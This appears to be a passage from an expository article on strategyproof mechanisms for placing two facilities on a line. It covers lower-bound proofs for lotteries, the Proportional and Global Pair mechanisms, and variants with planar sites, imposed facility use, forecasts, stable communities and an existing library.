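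Let a be the expected distance from 1/2 to the nearest facility in profile A, and b the same distance in profile B. The only incentive constraint the proof needs is that the agent in the hamlet must not gain by reporting −100, which gives a ≤ b.

It also needs two facts about distances. For any pair of sites, let d(z) be the distance from a point z to the nearer site. Then

d(0) + d(1/2) + d(1) ≥ 1/2

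d(−m) + m · d(0) + m · d(1) ≥ m.

Each line has three points and only two facilities, so two of the points share a nearest facility. Their distances to it add up to at least the distance between them. In the first line, any two points are at least 1/2 apart. In the second, if 0 and 1 share a facility, d(0) + d(1) is at least 1, so multiplying by the weight m gives at least m. If −m shares a facility with 0 or 1, their two distances add up to at least m. Both inequalities hold for every pair of facility locations, so they also hold for the expected distances under any lottery.

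In profile A, 100 agents are at each end and 59 are in the middle. If there were 100 in the middle too, the first inequality would give a social cost of at least 50. Having 41 fewer agents there lowers this bound by 41a, to 50 − 41a.

In profile B, the second inequality implies that the distant agent and the villagers walk at least 100 in total. The 58 agents left in the hamlet each walk b, which is at least a. The social cost is therefore at least 100 + 58a.

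The table shows what this means for different values of a.

| a | Cost in A, at least | Multiple of OPT | Cost in B, at least | Multiple of OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.69 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 41.8 | 1.42 | 111.6 | 1.12 |
| 0.353 | 35.5 | 1.205 | 120.5 | 1.205 |
| 0.5 | 29.5 | 1 | 129 | 1.29 |

If the lottery often builds in the hamlet in profile A, the villagers walk too far. If it rarely builds there, it must also keep facilities away from the hamlet in profile B, or an agent could gain by lying. The best compromise is a = 0.353, so no strategyproof lottery for 259 agents has a ratio below about 1.205.

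The incentive constraint applies to one agent, but the 58 neighbours she leaves behind live at the same point and so have the same expected distance, b. Every 100 metres added to b adds 5.8 kilometres to the social cost. The constraint concerns the distance from her true home, so it does not weaken as her false report moves farther away. The report can be distant enough to change the best placement completely, which was impossible in the 2009 construction.

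For general m and k, Ma and Peng obtain the bound

m(2m − k − 1) / ( k(k − 1) + 2m(m − k) ).

The bound depends on k, the number of agents in the hamlet. With m = 100 and k = 2, it is only 1.005, because one agent remains in the hamlet after the liar's misreport. With k = 99 it is 1.010, because the hamlet is then almost as large as a village, and building there in profile A costs 50 when OPT is 49.5. The bound is largest when k is (2 − √2)m, about 0.586m, and it approaches (1 + √2)/2 as m grows. With eight agents, three at each end and two in the middle, it is already 1.125.

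Like the deterministic bound, this one also holds on a street with fixed ends.

### What the gap means

The best possible ratio for a strategyproof lottery on a line is therefore known only to lie between about 1.207 and 3.519. No newer bound seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026. If the residents of a town would walk 10 kilometres in total under the best placement, a planner can use a strategyproof lottery to guarantee an expected total of at most 35.2 kilometres, but no such lottery can guarantee less than about 12.1.

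The known lotteries do fairly well on the two profiles used to prove the lower bound. The ratios below are for m = 100 and k = 59.

| Profile | Proportional | Global Pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| B | 1.30 | 1.28 |

The profiles on which they approach 4 times OPT are quite different, and nobody has shown that every strategyproof lottery must do badly there.

The limit of 3.519 applies only to fixed mixtures of the Proportional mechanism and Global Pair, not to lotteries that draw agents with other odds or build at points nobody reported. The planner could also choose the mixture after seeing the reports, using Global Pair more often when the agents live close to the two best sites, but an agent could then lie to change the mixture. Even with honest reports, the known guarantees would not improve, because at a dispersion of about 0.519, Jia's bound for the Proportional mechanism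 and the bound for Global Pair are both about 3.519.

### What would close it

Lowering the upper bound requires a new lottery and proofs that, on every profile, no agent can gain by lying and the cost stays low. The Random-Anchor Volume rule of Aziz and colleagues does not lower the bound, because with two facilities it is the same as the Proportional mechanism.

A third lottery could improve the mixture even if its own ratio is not low. The value 3.519 comes from two kinds of profile, the crowd with a close neighbour and the two crowds with one agent beyond them. If we give the first kind a weight of 48 per cent and the second 52 per cent, the Proportional mechanism and Global Pair both have an average ratio of about 3.519. A third lottery can improve the mixture only if its average with these weights is lower.

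Raising the lower bound requires more profiles. With m = 100 and k = 59, profiles A and B cannot give more than 1.205, because the following lottery achieves that on both:

- In profile A, it builds at 0 and 1 with a probability of 71 per cent, and otherwise at 0 and 1/2.
- In profile B, it builds at −100 and 0 with a probability of 71 per cent, and otherwise at −100 and 1/2.

The agent in the hamlet has the same expected distance in both profiles, so she gains nothing by lying. To rule out this lottery, a proof would have to show that it allows a profitable lie or has a high cost on some third profile. Ma and Peng leave open whether using more profiles would give a better bound.

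Computers could help with the search. A lottery's expected distances and costs are weighted sums of its probabilities, so with finitely many profiles and sites, finding the best lottery is a linear program, a standard optimization problem. Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem whose solutions are weights for combining the constraints into a lower bound. The proof with 259 agents has this form. Multiplying the cost in profile A by 58/41 and adding the cost in profile B cancels the terms containing a and gives a total of at least 170.7. The same combination of the two optimal costs is 141.7, so the lower bound on the ratio is about 1.205.

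In *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs*, Rogowski and Dziubiński (2026) apply this method to lotteries for one facility on networks. They prove that any strategyproof lottery on the whole network yields one on a suitable finite set of points with no worse ratio, so a lower bound for the finite set also holds for the whole network. For upper bounds, they used language models to search for good lotteries, then an exact program to check that no agent gains by lying and that the ratio holds for all agent positions. For three agents on a cycle, the best ratio is between 1.0591 and 1.1075.

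With two facilities on a line, a proof that the best ratio is high needs more than a few agents. Two-Extremes is optimal for three agents, and a lottery that Lu and colleagues described in 2009 has a ratio of n/2 for n agents. A proof that the best ratio is above 3 therefore needs at least seven agents, and a proof that it is above 3.5 needs at least eight. Eight agents and only 20 possible positions already give about 2.2 million profiles, even if we ignore which agent is where.

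## What changes when the assumptions are relaxed

In the previous sections, the planner has to rule out every profitable lie, build on the street, let residents use whichever facility they like, and rely only on their reports. Dropping one of these requirements can help her a great deal or hardly at all.

### Allowing limited gains from lying

Under the rule that always picks the best placement, a lie can shorten a walk by an arbitrarily large factor. A planner might settle for a limit on that factor. Fullerton and colleagues call a mechanism λ-strategyproof if

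cost( f(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ), xᵢ ) ≤ λ · cost( f(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ), xᵢ )

for every agent i, every location profile x and every false report xᵢ′. With λ = 1 this is ordinary strategyproofness. A mechanism is constant-strategyproof if the same λ works for any number of agents. The idea is that people won't bother to lie for a small gain. But the limit applies to the factor and not to the distance, so even with λ = 2 a lie may save someone 5 kilometres of a 10-kilometre walk.

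On the line, it doesn't help to relax strategyproofness by requiring only that an agent's cost when she is honest be at most λ times her cost from any other report. Fullerton and colleagues point out that the loss still grows in proportion to n, because the proof of the (n − 1)/2 bound still works. If a facility stands at z and an agent moves to z, her old report would still place a facility there and give her zero cost. Her cost when she is honest can be at most λ times zero, so the facility must stay at z, as it does under a strategyproof mechanism.

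In the other step of that proof, a crowd is just inside a gap in its option set. The crowd may no longer get the nearest site in the set, but if it is close enough to one end of the gap, it still gets a site on that side. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the bound of (n − 1)/2 holds however large λ is.

### Building off the street

Fullerton and colleagues therefore relax a second assumption. The agents still live on the line, but the facilities may stand anywhere in the plane. Their first planar mechanism finds the best placement on the line and then moves each facility away from the line by

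OPT / (number of agents it serves).

An agent travels along the street and then up to the facility, so her cost is the sum of the two distances. The table shows how this affects the lie told by the agent at −10 when the others are at 0, 0 and 11.

| | She reports −10 | She reports −12 |
|---|---|---|
| Best sites on the line | 0 and 11 | −12 and 0 |
| OPT for the reported positions | 10 | 11 |
| Distances from the line | 3.33 and 10 | 11 and 3.67 |
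| Her cost | 10 + 3.33 = 13.33 | 2 + 11 = 13 |

On the line, this lie cut her walk from 10 to 2. Now it shortens it by only 0.33, because a facility that serves a single agent is placed at a distance of OPT from the street. Her lie can move the facility to her end of the street, but no closer to her than OPT.

Her best lie is now to report 0. The reported positions are then 0, 0, 0 and 11, their OPT is zero, and the mechanism places both facilities on the street. She walks 10 instead of 13.33, so she gains a factor of 4/3. Fullerton and colleagues prove that under this mechanism no lie gains more than a factor of 3/(2 − √3), about 11.2.

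Suppose an agent has a cost of d when she is honest, and can lie to bring a facility almost directly opposite her home. Some of the agents who would use that facility live close to her. They also have costs of nearly d when she is honest, so if there are many of them, OPT must be large. The other users live farther away and add to OPT because they have to walk to the site. In either case, OPT for the false profile is at least d/11.2 for each user of the facility. The facility's distance from the street is OPT divided by the number of its users, so she has to travel at least d/11.2 to reach it.

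The social cost is at most 3 · OPT, because all users together travel OPT along the street, and the users of each of the two facilities together travel at most OPT off it. The example reaches this limit, because the costs of 13.33, 3.33, 3.33 and 10 add up to 30, while OPT is 10.

Two thirds of that total is travel added only to make lying less attractive. Fullerton and colleagues compare this to "money burning", in which a planner deliberately wastes something to keep people honest. Two-Extremes is fully strategyproof and has a social cost of only 20 in this example. Its ratio of n − 2 exceeds 3 only when there are more than five agents. The planar mechanism's guarantee also assumes honest reports, although agents still have some reason to lie.

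A small change in one report can still move these facilities a long way. A second planar mechanism avoids this and is also constant-strategyproof, but its social cost can be up to 15 · OPT. It starts the left facility at the left end and moves it inwards until the agents it has passed are a total distance of OPT from it, then does the same with the right facility from the right end. If the two would cross, both go to the mean. In the example, the facilities are at 0 and 1 along the street if the agent at −10 is honest, and at −1 and 0 if she reports −12, so each moves only 1. But with honest reports both are 20 away from the street, and the social cost is 100.

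### Telling people which facility to use

A planner who can't charge agents may still control which facilities they use, for example by issuing library cards that are valid at only one branch. Fotakis and Tzamos describe imposing mechanisms, which can forbid an agent to use some of the facilities, and study a version called winner-imposing. According to *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (2015), an agent whose reported position receives a facility must use that facility under this rule, and everyone else goes to the nearest one. A winner who reported honestly loses nothing, because the facility is at her true position, but a winner who lied has to travel to the position she reported.

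This deters the lie in the earlier two-village example, where an agent at 60 reported 3,600 so that the villages had to share the other facility. She would now have to travel 3,540 instead of 0.1. It does not deter the agent at −10 who reports −12, because she wants to use the facility at −12. So the best placement still rewards lying, even if the planner has this power.

Fotakis and Tzamos applied the winner-imposing rule to the Proportional mechanism. With two facilities, that lottery is strategyproof without any enforcement. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space* (2020) recounts that it is not strategyproof with three or more. The winner-imposing version is, and its ratio for k facilities is at most 4k. For k = 2 this bound is 8, but the ratio is still 4 because honest agents travel exactly as they do under the ordinary Proportional mechanism.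 Enforcement therefore gains the planner nothing with two facilities, and it requires her to record who reported what and check those records when agents arrive at a facility.

### Knowing something about the population

Often, only some of the people who will use the facilities report their positions to the planner. Auricchio and Zhang (2026), in *The Facility Location Problem with Aleatory Agents*, study a planner who builds two facilities with room for exactly c people each, for 2c users in total. Some users report their positions, and the rest are drawn at random from a population whose distribution the planner doesn't know. She can ask for some of its quantiles, such as the point that has a quarter of the population to its left.

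The ratio is the sum of the reporting users' distances and the other users' expected distances, divided by the smallest possible sum, for the worst reports and distribution. The table gives the ratios that strategyproof mechanisms can guarantee.

| Quantiles the planner knows | At most c people report | More than c people report |
|---|---|---|
| None | No bound is possible | 3(c − 1) |
| A few, well chosen | 3(c − 1) | 3(c − 1) |
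| One for each user who doesn't report | 3 | 3(c − 1) |

No bound is possible in the first case. Suppose everyone who reports lives at 1. The others may be c people at 0 and some more at 1. Facilities at 0 and 1 would then leave nobody with any distance to travel, but the planner has no reason to build at 0. Badly chosen quantiles don't help either. If she asks only for the points with 5, 10 and 15 per cent of the population to their left, she learns only that the other 85 per cent live no further left than the last of these points.

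If the planner has one quantile for each silent user, it can treat the quantiles as phantom reports, add them to the real ones, and build the facilities about a quarter and three quarters of the way along the combined list. In the original problem, this kind of rule has an unbounded ratio because it can leave a lone distant user without a facility nearby. With 2c users and c places in each facility, the best placement always splits the users into a left half and a right half, so a lone user can't have a facility to herself. The ratio of 3 depends on these capacity limits as well as on the quantiles.

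Capacity limits also create a new reason to lie. Suppose each facility can serve five people. Eight people report 0, 1, 1, 2, 9, 9, 9 and 9, and two more will arrive at locations drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best sites are 0.75 and 9. The person at 2 is sixth from the left, so she must travel 7 to the facility at 9. If she reports 0.75 instead, she takes the place of someone at 1 and travels only 1.25.

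### Forecasts that may be wrong

A planner might have a forecast of each agent's position, perhaps from an old census. Xu and Lu (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Predictions*, use such a forecast to choose the dictator in the one-dictator mechanism. The planner finds the best placement for the predicted positions, and the agent predicted to be at the facility that serves more agents becomes the dictator. The mechanism then runs on the actual reports. No report influences the choice of dictator, so the mechanism remains strategyproof.

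If the forecast is right, the ratio is at most 1 + n/2. Everyone in the larger group can use the dictator's facility, which is at that group's best site. The smaller group has at most n/2 members, and each walks at most OPT farther than under the best placement. If the forecast is wrong, the dictator may be any agent, and the ratio is at most n − 1.

The improvement is small. On the earlier profile with one agent at −1, 50 at 0 and 49 at 1, a perfect forecast makes an agent at 0 the dictator, but the social cost is still 50 times OPT. Xu and Lu asked whether another mechanism could achieve a ratio that grows more slowly than n with a correct forecast, while keeping a bounded ratio when the forecast is wrong. The n/4 bound described earlier, which Lu and colleagues proved in 2024, rules this out for deterministic mechanisms.

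That result applies to a planner who wants protection even from a worthless forecast. Barak, Gupta and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *MAC Advice for Facility Location Mechanism Design*, consider a mostly reliable forecast, in which at most a fraction δ of the predicted positions are wrong, though these may be off by any distance.

A planner with a forecast of the agents' positions shouldn't just build at the best sites for that forecast, even if it is mostly correct. Suppose 50 agents live at 0 and 50 at 1, and the forecast is correct except that it puts one of the agents at 1,000 instead of 1. The best sites for the forecast are 0 and 1,000, so the 50 agents at 1 each travel a distance of 1, although the optimal total distance is zero. The planner avoids this problem if she knows that each facility should serve a reasonably large share of the agents, since she would then not build at 1,000. Barak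 and colleagues show that in this case a deterministic strategyproof mechanism can have an approximation ratio that doesn't grow with n.

Without that knowledge, they use a lottery whose ratio is 3.6 plus a term that shrinks in proportion to δ. In 2024 this improved on the best lottery without a forecast, which had a ratio of 4. Since August 2026, however, the mixture of the Proportional and Global Pair mechanisms has achieved about 3.519 on the line without a forecast.

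### Communities that are clearly separate

The planner may know in advance that the agents live in two distinct communities. Fotakis and Patsilinakos make this precise by requiring the profile to be γ-stable, meaning that the best grouping stays the same when any of the distances between neighbouring agents shrink by a factor of up to γ. The gap between the two groups is then at least (γ − 1)²/(2γ) times the length of either group. This factor is 1 for γ = 2 + √3 (about 3.73) and 1.6 for γ = 5.

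If the true profile is (2 + √3)-stable and each group has at least two members, the planner can use the best placement, and the loss disappears. But she must first check that the reported positions also form two groups with a large enough gap and no group of one. If they don't, she builds nothing. Fotakis and Patsilinakos prove that no lie that passes this check helps the liar. The agent at 60 who reports 3,600 fails the check because she would form a group of one.

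The planner has to be willing to carry out the threat to build no libraries, and many towns would rather have badly placed libraries than none. The promise that the agents live in two separate communities also has to be true. If it isn't, a lie can make it look true, and the planner can't tell the difference.

The check would also leave a town without libraries if one of its residents really does live alone, far from everyone else. Fotakis and Patsilinakos offer three ways to include such residents:

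- The planner adds the winner-imposing rule to the best placement. An agent who invents a remote address then has to travel there.
- In 5-stable profiles, she builds at the second report from the right in each group, or at the only report if there is just one. The ratio is at most (n − 2)/2.
- In 5-stable profiles, she draws one agent at random from each group and builds at their reports. The ratio is at most 2.

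In the example with two villages, one with agents at 0, 0.9 and 1 and the other with agents at 60, 60.1, 61, 61.1 and 62, the second rule builds at 0.9 and 61.1. The social cost is 4.1, while OPT is 4. If the agent at 60 reports 3,600, the other seven agents form one group, and the second report from the right in that group is still 61.1, so she walks 1.1 whether she lies or not. The rule does badly when most of a village lives at one spot and two people live a little to the right of it, because everyone at that spot then walks to the nearer of those two.

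The random rule does well on some profiles where Two-Extremes does badly. With one agent at 0, ten at 0.01 and one at 1, Two-Extremes has a cost of ten times OPT. The random rule has an expected cost of about 1.8 times OPT, because it picks the agent at 0 from the left group with probability only 1/11.

### When one library already exists

Qin and colleagues study the case where one facility already exists, as when a town with one library wants a second. They put the existing facility at 0 and ask where the new one should go, with everyone using the nearer of the two. OPT is now the smallest social cost over all positions of the new facility. The planner chooses only one site, as in the problem that the median solves, but here the median is no longer a solution.

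When one library already exists and the planner picks the best site for a second, an agent can still gain by lying. Suppose the existing library is at 0 and two agents live at −3 and 4. The best new site is 4, so the agent at −3 walks 3 to the existing library. If she reports −5 instead, the new library goes to −5 and she walks only 2. The agent at −10 gains from the same kind of lie in the earlier example, where two agents at 0 take the place of the existing library.

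Qin and colleagues use the one-dictator mechanism with the existing library's location in place of the dictator's. Its ratio is n, and the worst case again has one agent at −1 and all the others at 1. If all the agents live on the same side of the existing library, the mechanism builds at the reported location farthest from it, and the ratio is at most n − 1.

They prove a lower bound of only 1.5 for deterministic mechanisms and conjecture that the true bound grows in proportion to n. The gap argument from the 2010 proof for two facilities shows that the conjecture is right. Suppose that n − 1 agents are between 0 and 1, one agent is at 1, and a strategyproof mechanism has a bounded ratio.

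1. The crowd's option set has a gap between 0 and 1. If it had none, the crowd could get the new library wherever it lived, even right beside the existing one. The lone agent would then walk almost a distance of 1, while OPT would be close to zero.
2. Call the right end of the gap r. It is at most 1, because the mechanism must build at 1 if the crowd reports 1.
3. Let the crowd live a tiny distance ε to the left of r. The mechanism builds at r, the nearest point of the option set.
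4. Now move the lone agent to r. The library stays there, and each of the n − 1 agents in the crowd walks ε. A library at the crowd's position would leave only the lone agent to walk, so OPT is ε.

When one library already exists and a deterministic strategyproof mechanism chooses only the second site, its approximation ratio is at least n − 1. The upper bound is also n − 1 when all the agents live on one side of the existing library. Choosing only the second site therefore does not allow a better ratio than choosing both, where the best ratio is n − 2.

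A randomized rule avoids this growth. It picks one agent with probability proportional to her distance from the existing library and builds the new one at the location she reports. Qin and colleagues quote a ratio of 6 for this rule, but Barak and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that its ratio on the line is exactly 3. The rule is a variant of the Proportional mechanism, and the earlier proof of strategyproofness applies to it because that proof holds for any fixed anchor, including an existing library.

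Suppose the existing library is at 0, a village of 100 people is at 990 metres, and one house is at 1,000 metres. The deterministic mechanism builds the second library at the house, so the villagers walk a total of 1,000 metres. Building it in the village would reduce the total to 10 metres. The lottery picks the house with 1 per cent probability, so the expected total is about 20 metres.
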